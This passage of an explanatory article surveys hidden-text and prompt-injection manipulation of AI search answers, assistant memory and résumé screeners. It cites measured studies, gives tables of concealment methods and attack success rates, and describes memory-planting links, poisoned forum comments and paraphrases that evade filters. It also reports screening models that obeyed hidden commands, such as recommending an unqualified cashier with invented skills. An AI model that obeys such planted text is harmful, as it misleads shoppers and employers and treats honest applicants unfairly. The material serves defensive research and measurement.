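So hidden keywords were enough to get a page retrieved for every query. That result depends on the index reading the hidden fields, as AltaVista's did in the 1990s. The collection also had no links or publisher reputations, which on the real web would count against an unknown page.

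The filter gives each retrieved page a risk score:

risk = σ( b + β₁r + β₂a + β₃i + β₄ar + β₅ir )

Here r is the page's relevance score from the retriever, a measures signs of search spam such as repetition, and i measures how much the text resembles an instruction. The last two terms multiply a and i by r, so that a suspicious page can count as riskier if it ranks well. The numbers b and β₁ to β₅ come from training, and σ converts the total to a value between 0 and 1. The filter drops any page that scores above about 0.974 and replaces it with the next page in the ranking.

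Zhou and colleagues chose that threshold so that the filter would wrongly drop at most 0.5% of clean pages in a calibration set. On the test queries, it wrongly dropped 0.59 to 0.65%, and ranking quality hardly changed.

Using both types of warning sign worked better than using either alone. A filter that looked only for search spam let through 14% of the planted pages, about as many as the combined filter, but it removed so many good pages that nDCG@10, the ranking score from 0 to 1, fell by 0.11. A filter that looked only for instructions did little damage to the rankings but let through 42% of the planted pages. Instructions phrased as ordinary questions were among the hardest to catch. With one retrieval method, half the pages containing a question about a text's sentiment got past the combined filter.

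The study does not show that the filter prevents manipulated answers. In a follow-up test, the researchers gave 104 sets of retrieved pages to two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini. The filter removed the planted instruction from 83 of the sets. But even without the filter, the researchers could not confirm a single case in which either model followed an instruction, so they could not measure any reduction. Four cases remained unclear for each model.

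That zero is weak evidence that the models were safe. The instructions asked for unrelated tasks, such as encoding text in a cipher, and some answers that first looked like successes failed the check because the model had not produced the cipher. An instruction to favour one camera is easier to carry out, especially when the user has just asked which camera to buy. The models also got only 38 to 52% of the clean questions right on their main task, judging whether scientific claims were supported. The planted pages were fixed in advance, whereas a real spammer could revise a page until it passed the filter.

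### The invented hot-dog championship

Search Engine Land's *Hidden prompt injection* calls the technique "the black hat trick AI outgrew" and says that language models now block hidden prompts. The BBC journalist Thomas Germain used neither a command nor hidden text in early 2026, so such a block would not have stopped him.

Germain spent 20 minutes writing an article on his personal website about which technology journalists were best at eating hot dogs, and put himself first. He based the ranking on the nonexistent 2026 South Dakota International Hot Dog Championship, according to eDiscovery Today's *He Set Out to Fool the AI Models. He Succeeded* (2026). He invented some of his rivals, and the others were real journalists who had agreed to take part. Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026) reported that within a day, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the AI Overviews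 in Google's search results were repeating the claim, but Anthropic's Claude was not.

Unlike the Guardian, Germain let the services find the page, so the text got through all four stages on products in everyday use. He told Scientific American, in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, that his website did not get much traffic. He tried the experiment after a tip that people across the internet were already manipulating AI answers by publishing articles on their own sites.

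Germain's subject made his task much easier. Google's search data for it is a flat line, as Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* pointed out, so he had almost no competition. Rare terms had given spammers the same advantage in keyword search. The lack of competition also matters when the model writes its answer, because a model that finds only one page on a subject has nothing to compare it with. A false claim about a popular camera would have to compete with hundreds of reviews.

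Germain's claim was also easier to check than a hidden one. Anyone who opened his article could see that he had named himself champion. A shopper who opened the Guardian's fake page to check ChatGPT's praise would have seen the negative reviews but not the hidden text that had outweighed them.

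## Hidden instructions found on the public web in 2026

Experiments like these do not measure how often website owners hide text for AI systems to read. Google looked for real examples in Common Crawl, a public archive of websites whose monthly snapshots each hold two to three billion pages. It published the results in *AI threats in the wild* on 23 April 2026.

The search used three filters. A program first picked out pages with well-known injection phrases, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions. Google's Gemini model then judged the purpose of each suspicious passage and whether it fitted the rest of the page. Finally, people checked the results. The last two filters were needed because most of the first matches were harmless, coming from research papers, blog posts and security articles that quoted injections to explain them.

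Google sorted most of the genuine instructions into five categories:

- Pranks, such as invisible text that tells an assistant to change its tone.
- Guidance for AI summaries, such as a request to add context that readers need.
- Search promotion, which asks assistants to recommend a business over its competitors.
- Attempts to keep AI agents away, including one that lured them to a page that never finishes loading.
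- Malicious instructions to steal data or delete files from the user's computer.

Google gave no counts for any category. It noticed that one elaborate promotional prompt seemed to come from an automated search optimisation tool, which suggests that some website owners no longer have to write these prompts themselves.

When Google repeated the scan on several snapshots, it found 32% more malicious instructions in February 2026 than in November 2025. That figure counts only instructions aimed at theft or destruction. Google published no trend for search promotion, so the rise is not evidence that more businesses are hiding instructions to promote themselves. The rise is also hard to interpret because Google gave no counts, and an increase from 50 pages to 66 would be 32%. Google did not say whether it had adjusted for differences in snapshot size.

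The scan also could not find data injection, such as the hidden fake reviews in the Guardian's test or a hidden list of keywords, because it began with known command phrases. It missed most social media because Common Crawl skips pages that require a login or disallow crawlers.

### How many instructions, and how they were hidden

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), a second study from April, provided the counts that Google left out. The researchers searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, for 3,963 phrases. They reviewed the 27,860 matches and confirmed 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million.

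Another 3,312 instructions came from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for machines connected to the internet. Of the 15,387 instructions in the combined collection, 1,521 (10%) were meant to improve the reputation of a product, website or person. Many more were meant to make AI systems produce garbage (8,469), to protect personal information or copyrighted text (4,093), or to expose automated visitors (3,096). Some instructions belonged to more than one group.

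Even the 10% figure overstates how many people were promoting something. In 542 cases the instruction was to cite a particular source, and 541 of these appear to come from a single website that repeated the same wording on 540 pages. All the promotional instructions came from 139 hosts, or roughly 139 websites.

Khodayari and colleagues found that 99% of the instructions were meant to replace the model's task. That share is high partly because they searched for phrases that do this. Like Google, they would have missed hidden keywords and claims.

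About 70% of the instructions were in parts of a page that browsers never display, such as comments, metadata and HTTP headers (fields a web server sends before the page). For the rest, the researchers loaded each page in a browser and checked whether a visitor could see the text. The table gives the main ways this text was hidden. An instruction can appear in more than one row.

| Method of hiding | Instructions | Hosts |
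|---|---|---|
| Low contrast with the background | 2,397 | 54 |
| Another element covering the text | 1,860 | 37 |
| Font size of one pixel or less | 1,358 | 11 |
| Element one pixel or less in width or height | 851 | 27 |
| Element set not to display | 281 | 18 |
| Position off the screen | 20 | 5 |
| Full transparency | 20 | 3 |

The first row probably includes some text that visitors could read, because the study counted any text with a contrast ratio below 4.5 to 1, the minimum that accessibility guidelines recommend for ordinary text. Pale grey letters on white can fall below that minimum and still be legible.

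The researchers also tested whether 13 models would follow the instructions when summarising a page. Compliance was highest, at 8%, among smaller models that received the page as plain text. It fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page kept its structure. Many of the instructions asked for nonsense, so these rates may not apply to a request to favour a product.

### Unit 42's cases

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found more examples in the company's data on web pages and described 12 in detail.

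| What the instruction tried to make an AI do | How it was hidden |
|---|---|
| Present a fake betting site as the only trusted one | Visible in the page footer |
| Delete a database | Set not to display |
| Subscribe the user to a paid plan | Added by a script |
| Delete all files and crash the computer | Set not to display |
| Donate money | Placed in the attributes of meta tags |
| Buy running shoes | Positioned off the screen |
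| Send $5,000 through PayPal | Set not to display |
| Reveal a company's contact data | Visible in the page footer |
| Rate a job candidate as extremely qualified | Transparent and off the screen |
| Produce nonsense | Transparent and shrunk to zero size |
| Print one word five million times | Set not to display |
| Write only positive reviews of a spa | Zero size, in the background's colour |

Only the betting site and the spa were trying to promote a business to people asking an AI for advice. The spa's owner used methods familiar to keyword stuffers. The betting site's text was visible, but in a footer that few visitors read.

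The most elaborate example, which Unit 42 first reported in December 2025, was an advertisement for "military glasses" with a false discount and invented customer comments. Its page contained 24 attempts to persuade an AI advertisement checker to approve it. Some used white text on a white background, zero-size letters or text positioned off the screen. Others used a script that waited before decoding the instruction and adding it to the page, so a scanner that read only the original file would not find it. The advertiser had labelled the methods in the page's code. Using many methods made it more likely that at least one copy of the instruction would survive text extraction.

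Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such a page fooling a working advertisement checker. Its cases show what people have tried, and it rated their severity by the harm a successful attack would do.

Across Unit 42's whole collection, 37.8% of the instructions were in visible text. Text that matched the background colour, had zero size or was positioned off-screen together accounted for about 15%. Attempts to promote malicious sites in AI recommendations made up 8.1%. Unit 42 did not say how many pages these percentages were based on, and its collection may contain unusually many dangerous sites because the company looks for threats.

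### Prompts in "Summarize with AI" links

Over 60 days, Microsoft's security researchers reviewed links to AI assistants that appeared in email traffic. Microsoft (2026) reported on 10 February that 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies had tried to plant a recommendation in an assistant's memory. The companies had put the prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons and similar links.

The method relies on two ordinary features of AI assistants. Many accept a prompt as part of a web address, so a link can open the assistant with a request already filled in. Many also have a memory that stores facts and preferences for later conversations. When a reader clicks the button, the assistant receives a request to summarise the page, as the reader expects, followed by an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Weeks later, the assistant might favour that company when the reader asks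 what to buy, and the reader would have no reason to connect the answer with the button.

A planted memory can affect later answers even if the assistant never opens the page again. Hidden text on a page has an effect only when the assistant reads that page, and other text the assistant has read may outweigh it. The prompt that plants the memory arrives as the user's own message, so a model trained to ignore commands in outside text may still obey it. Comparing the page's extracted text with what appears on the screen would not reveal the prompt, because it is in the link's address.

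The method requires a click and changes the memory of only one user's assistant. A cautious reader can see the address by hovering over the button, and most assistants let users view and delete stored memories.

Every company that Microsoft identified was a legitimate business, and one sold security products. Several prompts promoted health or financial sites, and the most aggressive inserted whole passages of marketing copy. Website owners needed little skill, because free tools could add the buttons. Their makers advertised them as a way to "build presence in AI memory."

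Microsoft gave no success rates, and its study did not measure how many people clicked the links or how many recommendations changed. The company said that results varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. The 31 companies are those whose links appeared in the email traffic it examined, so the true number is probably higher.

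### What Google's policy change covers

On 15 May 2026 Google changed the definition of spam that opens its spam policies. Schwartz's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode* prints both versions. The old one defined spam as techniques to deceive users or to manipulate Google's search systems into ranking content highly. The new one refers to "featuring content prominently" and gives attempts to manipulate AI responses as an example. Google made the change to clarify that the policies apply to all of Google Search, according to its *Latest documentation updates*.

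The change probably matters little for white text on a white background, which Google's rules already banned whether it contained keywords or commands. The new wording is more useful against visible text. Germain's article about hot dogs was an attempt to manipulate AI responses, though it contained no hidden text and did not need to outrank competing pages.

Google's policy does not mention prompt injection by name, and it applies only to Google Search. A "Summarize with AI" link that opens another company's assistant does not clearly break it. Google also does not explain how it would treat hidden text addressed only to ChatGPT.

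Google enforces the policy partly through spam updates, which it describes as notable improvements to automated systems such as SpamBrain, its AI-based spam detector. It had released four in 2026 by early October, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds*. At least one, in March, came before the new definition. In August, Montti (2026) noted in *Reports Indicate Google's Spam Update Focused On SEO AI Content* that a later update seems to have targeted mass-produced AI articles.

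In April Google said it might also penalise sites manually in response to spam reports from the public. Google named BMW as a penalised site in 2006, but so far it does not appear to have publicly named any site it penalised for hiding instructions from readers.

The best evidence that Google's AI answers have become harder to manipulate concerns visible text. Lily Ray, a search consultant, examined 100 queries about business software. Some companies had published "best of" lists that ranked themselves first. Rijo reported that 83% of the Google AI answers that cited such a list did not recommend the company that published it. That figure alone does not show that the policy change was responsible. Rijo also pointed out that Ray has a commercial interest, because consultants in her field sell help to companies that Google has penalised.

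### Why enforcement at the source is hard

In October, Google extended its guidance on spam that users post on other people's sites. The guidance now names tools for publishing shared pages, generated content and web apps (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Updates User-Generated Spam Guidance To Specify Tools & More*). Montti (2026), in *Google Signals A Wider Crackdown On UGC SEO Spam*, took this as a sign of where penalties were heading. Such spam is a harder problem than BMW's doorway pages because the site's owner did not write it and may not know it is there.

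The Cornell Tech paper *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) explains why this matters for AI answers. It studied agents that run many web searches and write a long report with citations. The researchers asked three open systems 176 questions on 11 topics. Between 17% and 23% of the pages the systems retrieved came from sites such as Reddit, Wikipedia and YouTube, where anyone can contribute. *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* (Southern, 2026) used the paper to argue that Google would struggle to enforce its new wording at the source.

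The same few pages also kept coming up. One system retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group about comparing products. A comment on a page that already ranks well may therefore be enough for a spammer, who doesn't need to guess the user's exact question or build a high-ranking page.

The researchers simulated this by altering search results before they reached the agents, without posting anything on the real web. In one example, they added 12 words praising an invented Mexican restaurant to the search excerpt of a Reddit thread about food in Austin. The agent's report called the restaurant "highly recommended". Across all topics, adding about 13 words to one page's excerpt got the promoted name into 22 to 37% of reports, depending on the system. The added text was an ordinary recommendation that contained no commands and wasn't hidden.

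That makes it difficult to enforce a ban at the source. Removing a whole Reddit thread from search would also remove the honest advice in it. The planted sentence is also hard to detect. The researchers tried three standard tests that flag text a language model predicts poorly, much as Ntoulas and colleagues had looked for rare sequences of words in 2006. The planted text turned out to be slightly more fluent than what people normally write on these sites, so a filter that removed the strangest text would have removed the wrong comments. Even when the tests were reversed to flag the most predictable text, the best one scored 0.675, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

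The simplest defence is to ignore sites where anyone can post. When the researchers blocked eight such sites in one system, the average quality score of its reports fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They still object that this defence lowers quality, arguing that the score, which came from a language model, fails to capture what first-hand accounts add. That may be true, but it leaves the loss of quality largely unmeasured.

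They also objected to the cost of having a language model screen each retrieved text. Screening only the pages that anyone can edit would add 7 to 11% to the number of model calls, which seems affordable for a commercial service. The researchers did not test how well this limited screening would work.

The researchers also did not test how long a planted comment would survive. Moderators delete spam, and some Reddit communities tightened their moderation after an early version of the paper became public. Moderators of communities about medical supplements said that people were already trying to plant such text. The researchers then simulated an attack on 460 questions about supplements and got a nonexistent compound into 10% of the reports.

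A search service can also act after it has found a page. In *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, Li, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a reranker to demote pages rewritten to attract AI citations. They also gave the answering model guidance on using its sources. The average success rate across seven kinds of attack fell from 50% to 6%, while the system retained 94% of its use of legitimate evidence. Those attacks rewrote documents, so the result may not apply to a single sentence added to a long thread.

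Platforms can catch campaigns that no single page would reveal. For *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid a Chinese marketing company to publish two articles about a company that did not exist. Starting from the accounts that posted the articles, they searched for the names of other clients and found more accounts promoting those clients. They counted an active account as part of the network if it wrote about several clients, shared copied titles with another account, or posted about a client within a day of at least two other accounts. A person then checked a sample without seeing these signals, and 92% of the accounts the rule had accepted appeared to belong to the network.

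The researchers analysed 1,985 accounts on three platforms and attributed about 466,000 promotional articles to them. Khodayari and colleagues had found only 1,521 promotional instructions. The counts come from different parts of the web and are not directly comparable, but the gap suggests that a search for injected commands can miss a lot of promotion. Most articles in the network read like normal reviews or rankings.

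The network's articles did reach AI answers. Tang and colleagues asked nine AI services questions, including ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews, and traced the pages the services cited. Accounts in the network had written 4.5% of the cited pages the researchers could retrieve. The share rose to 20% under the loosest definition, which also counted genuine coverage of the network's clients. Both figures would probably be lower for everyday questions, because the researchers chose questions the network's articles had been written to answer.

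Tang and colleagues concluded that platforms need to look at how accounts behave as well as at the content of each article. They mapped the network using public lists of articles. The platforms also hold login and registration records, which should make it easier for them to connect the accounts.

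## Hidden text in résumés

Job applicants hid keywords in their résumés before employers began using language models to read them. Large employers usually keep applications in an applicant tracking system, a database that recruiters can search and sort. *Your AI Resume Hacks Probably Won’t Fool Hiring Algorithms* (Rumage, 2025) says that for years these systems ranked applicants by how closely the words in their résumés matched the job description. If the description asked for "leadership", an applicant who wrote "ran a team of six" could therefore rank below one who used the word itself.

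Some applicants responded by adding the missing words, or the whole job description, in white letters. Ogolini (2022), in *I Had To Reject The Application*, described this "white wording" as a trick circulating on Twitter again in November 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT came out. Its title comes from a recruiter who rejected an applicant for using the trick. Schneier (2023), in *Hacking AI Resume Screening with Text in a White Font*, expected people to notice eventually that such an applicant lacked the required skills, but did not rule out the trick working.

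The recruiters Rumage interviewed say hidden keywords never worked. Fortune (2024) reported that Tomas Chamorro-Premuzic of the staffing company ManpowerGroup disagreed. He said they did work on some systems, though they might account for only 10 or 15% of the variability between accepted and rejected résumés. He did not say where that figure came from.

### A count of 196,682 résumés

Zhang and colleagues studied how common the practice is in real résumés. They worked with hireEZ, a recruiting software company, which supplied two sets of résumés with the names and contact details removed.

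| | hireEZ's candidate-matching product | Employers' tracking systems |
|---|---|---|
| Period | July 2024 to November 2025 | July 2019 to December 2025 |
| Résumés | 83,277 | 113,405 |
| Flagged for hidden text | 993 (1.19%) | 1,037 (0.91%) |
| Of those, keywords or claims only | 90.5% | 95.7% |
| Of those, with a command to the software | 9.5% | 4.3% |

Of the 196,682 résumés, 2,030, or about 1%, appeared to contain hidden text meant to influence screening. Only about 140 of these contained a command. The rest contained data injections, most often a list of skills, but also job requirements copied word for word, or additional work experience, degrees or certificates.

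Zhang and colleagues suggest that applicants prefer keywords to commands because keywords work on more kinds of software. Many systems first sort a résumé into fields such as skills and education, then compare the fields with the job. A command may fit none of the fields and disappear at this step, but a hidden skill goes into the skills field with the visible ones. Habit may also explain part of the preference, since most of the hidden text in the 2019 résumés was already keywords.

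Applicants with a master's degree hid text slightly more often than those with a bachelor's degree, and entry-level applicants and executives did so more often than managers. Technology workers accounted for the most cases, mainly because so many of them applied. The differences between groups were small, and some categories had fewer than ten cases.

### Two detectors

The count depends on a program called the Hybrid Cascade Detector. Its first stage measures every piece of text in the PDF and picks out any that fails one of four tests:

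- The font is smaller than about 4 points.
- The colour of the letters is too close to the colour of the background.
- The area looks almost uniform when the program draws it, with a standard deviation in pixel brightness below 3.
- The letters leave almost no ink, so that less than 1.5% of the area's pixels differ from the background.

For the colour test, the program treats the red, green and blue values of a colour, each from 0 to 255, as coordinates and calculates the distance between the two colours:

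distance = √( (R₁ − R₂)² + (G₁ − G₂)² + (B₁ − B₂)² )

The program flags any text colour less than 15 from the background colour. Black is about 442 from white. A very pale grey with all three values at 250 is only 8.7 from white, so the program flags it. A grey at 240 is 26 from white and passes, though it is almost as hard to read.

Only about 2% of résumés contain text that fails the tests. In the second stage, a language model (GPT-5 in this study) classifies each suspicious excerpt as attempted manipulation or an accident. This stage is necessary because decorative lettering, leftover watermarks and unusual page headers can also fail the tests.

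The second program, the Visual Discrepancy Analyzer, turns each page into an image, extracts the text from the file separately, and gives both to a model that can read images. The model looks for words that are in the extracted text but not in the image, then judges whether someone hid them on purpose. Because the program has no rules about fonts or colours, it could catch a hiding method that nobody has written a rule for.

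| | Hybrid Cascade Detector | Visual Discrepancy Analyzer |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of 62,029 résumés | 793 | 602 |
| Share of flags that were right (estimate) | 86.1% | 92.7% |
| Average time per résumé | 1.35 seconds | 24.82 seconds |
| Cost per résumé | $0.0001 | $0.0134 |
| Cost for all the résumés | about $20 | about $2,680 |

The comparison covers only 62,029 of the 83,277 résumés in the first set, mainly because the analyzer timed out on long documents. Both programs flagged 517 résumés, and all 100 of these that the researchers inspected contained deliberately hidden text. Of 100 inspected résumés that only the cascade flagged, 60 contained such text. Only the analyzer flagged another 85, and 41 of those contained it. In many of the other 44, the model had wrongly reported that visible words were missing from the page. Zhang and colleagues used the cheaper cascade for the full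 count, and hireEZ now runs both programs.

The researchers call the 1% a conservative lower bound, because the detector must have missed some cases. Their checks give only weak support for this claim. About one in seven of the cascade's flags was probably a false alarm. Even with the 41 cases that only the analyzer caught, the checks imply about 724 real cases among the 62,029 résumés, fewer than the 793 the cascade flagged. The true rate is therefore higher than the flagged rate only if both programs missed a good many cases. The researchers inspected 100 résumés that neither program had flagged and found no hidden text, but a sample of that size cannot rule out hidden text in up to about 3% of unflagged résumés.

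### Why general detectors missed the hidden text

Zhang and colleagues also tried three general detectors of prompt injection on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which had confirmed hidden text. PromptArmor, which asks a language model whether a text contains an injection, found seven of the 100. Meta's Prompt Guard found five.

Both detectors look for commands, but over 90% of the hidden text in résumés contains none. As plain text, a hidden line naming three programming languages is identical to a visible one. The only evidence of manipulation is in the font, colour or position, which these detectors don't process. Detection is also harder in long documents because one injected line is a tiny part of the text.

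DataSentinel, the third detector, found 87 of the 100. But only 0.9% of its warnings were correct, so it must have flagged more than 9,000 of the 10,000 résumés. It uses a model trained to be easily disturbed by injected text, and treats the disturbance as the warning sign. A long but honest résumé may also disturb the model, though the study did not test this explanation.

Both résumé detectors had already caught all 100 positive cases, so the test shows that general detectors miss hidden text that is easy to find by looking at the page. It does not measure how well the new detectors would do on harder cases.

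### The peak in 2024

The longer data series shows no sustained rise in hidden text in résumés, although the study's abstract says it has become noticeably more common over the past one to two years. In employers' tracking systems, the rate stayed between 0.6 and 0.8% from late 2019 to the end of 2023, jumped to about 1.2% in both halves of 2024, and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. In the matching product, the rate fell from about 1.5% in mid-2024 to about 1.0% in late 2025.

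Zhang and colleagues suggest that publicity about prompt injection caused the jump and that fear of being caught caused the fall. Their finding that nearly all the hidden text contained no commands counts against the first explanation. Another possible cause of the jump is a TikTok trend that Rumage dates to 2024, when a creator said that pasting the job description into a résumé in small white letters had worked.

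The number of résumés with hidden text kept growing while the rate fell. Kingery (2026), in *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, a Duke University article about the study, says the number rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025 and presents this as a sign that the trend is accelerating. The researchers estimated the number by multiplying each month's rate by the total number of résumés the product received. If the rate fell by a third while the number rose sevenfold, the total must have grown roughly tenfold. The increase therefore came from the greater volume of résumés, and the average applicant had become less likely to hide text.

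Employers are dealing with more résumés that contain hidden text. *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (The Star, 2025) reports that Greenhouse, a hiring platform that handles some 300 million applications a year, estimated the rate at 1% of résumés in the first half of 2025. ManpowerGroup found hidden text in about 10% of the résumés it scanned with AI, or around 100,000 a year. *Can AI ‘prompt-injections’ actually help you land a job interview?* (Dodds, 2025) reports that Max Leaming, the company's head of data analytics, said the share of all its résumés was probably a single-digit percentage.

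Surveys produce much higher figures. Fortune (2025) reported that 41% of American job seekers in a Greenhouse survey admitted to using hidden text to get past AI filters. The survey counted people and the scans counted résumés, so someone who hid text in one application out of a hundred would raise the survey figure much more than the scan figure. Some people may also have misunderstood the question. Two in five applicants probably don't do this regularly, since Greenhouse's own software finds hidden text in one résumé in a hundred.

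### Hidden text and a model's verdict

Zhang and colleagues did not measure whether any of the hidden text worked. Their data did not include hiring decisions, and they did not test live systems because that could have harmed real applicants. The evidence on effectiveness comes from laboratory experiments with models released in 2025 or earlier.

Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, matched LinkedIn profiles with job advertisements and drew 150 pairs at random. Each model labelled the candidate as no match, a potential match or a strong match. The researchers then added one of four kinds of hidden text in one of four places, and counted a success if the label improved. The table shows the success rates for some of the 12 models and settings they tried.

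| Model | Job's keywords | Command to approve | Invented experience | False notice of easier requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 6.6% | 12.6% | 40.0% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.3% | 8.1% | 19.2% | 50.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.5% | 39.0% | 28.9% | 33.0% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning | 9.1% | 20.6% | 16.6% | 38.1% |
| GPT-5 mini, minimal reasoning | 93.7% | 92.3% | 97.1% | 95.9% |

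Keywords, the text applicants hide most often, were the weakest method in 10 of the 12 cases. Some of the lower rates may be due to chance, because a model can label the same résumé differently on a second attempt. Like keywords, invented experience contains no command, but it usually did better, probably because it looked like evidence.

The false notice said the employer had relaxed the job's requirements. It also told the model to rate every applicant as a strong match, so its success does not show that changing the requirements works better than giving an order. The models received the hidden text with its web formatting code, including comments that a program extracting only visible text would discard.

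Almost every attempt to manipulate GPT-5 mini succeeded when it did minimal reasoning, but only about a fifth did when it reasoned at length. Mu and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's safety training may have made the GPT-5 models vulnerable, because the training focuses on whether an answer is harmful and a favourable label looks harmless. That would not explain why GPT-5 mini did so much better with more reasoning.

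Hidden text could also get the models to accept candidates whom human reviewers rejected. Three people with hiring experience unanimously rejected 19 of the 61 pairs they reviewed. The models rejected these candidates 94.7% of the time without hidden text, but accepted them as potential or strong matches 42.2% of the time with it.

Acceptance rates varied widely between models even without manipulation. On 463 pairs, a small DeepSeek model accepted 80.3% of candidates as at least a potential match, while Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 19.9%. For many applicants, the employer's choice of model would have mattered more than any text they could have hidden in the file.

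Mu and colleagues also tested ways to make a model resist these attacks. Combining an instruction to reject cheats with extra training to recognise misplaced instructions cut the attacks' average success rate from 42% to 16%. The combination also cut the share of candidates with unaltered résumés that the model accepted from 46.2% to 26.8%, so an employer using it would have turned away many more honest applicants.

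### Reasoning models and a cashier's CV

More reasoning does not always help. In *Trojan Horses in Recruiting* (Wirth, 2026), two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B chose among three invented applicants for a data science job in Mannheim and wrote a letter recommending one. One applicant had a doctorate in computational linguistics, and another had a business degree and had worked only as a supermarket cashier. Both versions chose the applicant with the doctorate until Wirth added white text to the cashier's CV telling them to select him.

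Both versions then recommended the cashier. The standard version invented experience with Python, which a recruiter could have checked against the CV. The reasoning version wrote that a native German speaker would fit in better at a German company, which is harder to disprove. In a harder test, the hidden text also included instructions to present specific weaknesses as strengths, including a mediocre degree grade. The standard version did not follow the instruction about the grade. The reasoning version did, but its letter said that one weak skill had been "reframed as" a strength, which would have revealed the trick.

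Wirth presents this as a case study of what can go wrong and gives no success rates. The case suggests that when a reasoning model is fooled, its explanation may be more convincing, but this is the author's own judgment, since no recruiters read the letters. It is compatible with Mu and colleagues' finding that reasoning usually made models harder to influence.

### Ranking ten applicants

An employer with hundreds of applicants usually wants a ranking, so moving one applicant up moves others down. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) had two models rank ten invented applicants for an IT support job. They added to a résumé either a sentence praising the candidate or an instruction to rank the candidate first regardless of what the résumés contained. They repeated each test 100 times with the résumés in a different order.

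In one pool, all ten applicants had five years of experience. In the other, half had five years and half had ten. The table shows how many places the altered résumé rose on average.

| Whose résumé had the added text | DeepSeek-V3.2, praise | DeepSeek-V3.2, command | GPT-4o mini, praise | GPT-4o mini, command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of ten equal applicants | 4.2 | 4.1 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| A more experienced applicant in the mixed pool | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
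| A less experienced applicant in the mixed pool | 3.0 | 6.5 | 0.0 | 2.6 |

Among ten equally qualified applicants, the average rank is 5.5, so an applicant can gain at most 4.5 places on average. A single sentence of praise containing no new information produced nearly that gain with DeepSeek. The praise usually had little effect on GPT-4o mini, but the model often followed the command.

Baxi and colleagues conclude that the trick is less effective on average when applicants differ in quality, and that weaker candidates can occasionally overtake stronger ones. But by their figures for DeepSeek, the command must have lifted a less experienced applicant above all five of the more experienced ones in most rounds. The five less experienced applicants cannot have started lower than eighth place on average, so a rise of 6.5 places put them at 1.5 or better. The more experienced applicants gained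 only two places because they were already near the top.

### When many applicants use the trick

The researchers then added the text to more than one résumé at a time. In the pool of equals, the advantage shrank steadily as more résumés contained the text. With DeepSeek, almost none of the altered résumés rose once about eight of the ten contained it.

Much of this is simple arithmetic, because only one applicant can be first. Suppose the added text always lifts a résumé above those without it, and the applicants are otherwise equal. The average places would then be:

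| Résumés with the text, out of ten | Average place with it | Average place without it | Gain over 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 3 | 8 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 4.5 | 9.5 | 1 |
| 9 | 5 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 5.5 | – | 0 |

In this calculation, the gain disappears even though the model remains just as easy to fool. The measured advantage disappeared sooner, at about eight résumés, which suggests that DeepSeek also gave the text less weight when most applicants had it.

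Applicants might keep using hidden text even as the gain from it vanished. In the calculation, those with the text always rank five places above those without it, so the last applicant without it comes tenth. Adding the text would bring that person back to the middle. Rival sellers in the AI search tests by Nestaas and colleagues faced the same kind of dilemma. Baxi and colleagues did not measure how far the applicants without the text fell, so their experiment does not show whether the last applicant without it would have been better off adding it.

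Such crowding is rare at the rates found in real résumés. If 1% of applicants hide text, a pool of 100 has one of them on average, and the trick worked best when only one applicant used it. Most applicants who hide text hide only keywords, so a pool would need more than a thousand applicants before it was likely to include a hidden command.

### ResumeShield

Barach tested a set of filters and a way of building the prompt on 104 synthetic documents, 72 of which contained an injected instruction. Half the instructions used well-known wording and half used paraphrases meant to get past the filters. The screening program followed all 72 instructions when unprotected and none with the full defence.

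Those two figures are weak evidence about real hiring software, because the screener was a short program rather than a language model. It followed any instruction it recognised outside a marked block for the candidate's text and ignored everything inside the block. Putting the résumé in that block was therefore guaranteed to work perfectly. Barach acknowledges this and expects a real model to follow such markers only in part.

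The results for the filters are more informative because they depend less on that assumption. After the filters removed hidden elements, odd characters and known commands, 12 of the 72 attacks still worked, all of them paraphrased. The separate detector, which only raises warnings, flagged 68 of the 72 injected documents and none of the 32 clean ones. The four it missed all contained paraphrased instructions in visible text.

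Barach calls this a concealment dilemma. An applicant can rephrase the text to avoid a filter for suspicious wording, but hiding it creates a second warning sign, whatever the wording. Leaving the text visible removes that sign but lets any recruiter read it. The argument is sound for an employer whose software checks for hidden text and whose staff read the résumés. It is weaker for PDF résumés, which many people send, because this version of ResumeShield could not check PDF files.

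### The recruiters' case

Many recruiters say hidden text makes little difference in practice. Leaming told Dodds that the odds of success were "okay" two years earlier but had become very small, because good systems extract only the parts of a résumé they need. Mike Peditto, a recruiting consultant, said he couldn't think of any legitimate tracking system that hidden prompts would fool. He argued that these systems look for evidence of specific criteria, and that very few companies just ask ChatGPT whether a candidate is good. Other recruiters rely on "knockout questions" that applicants can't answer with hidden text, such as whether they speak Spanish.

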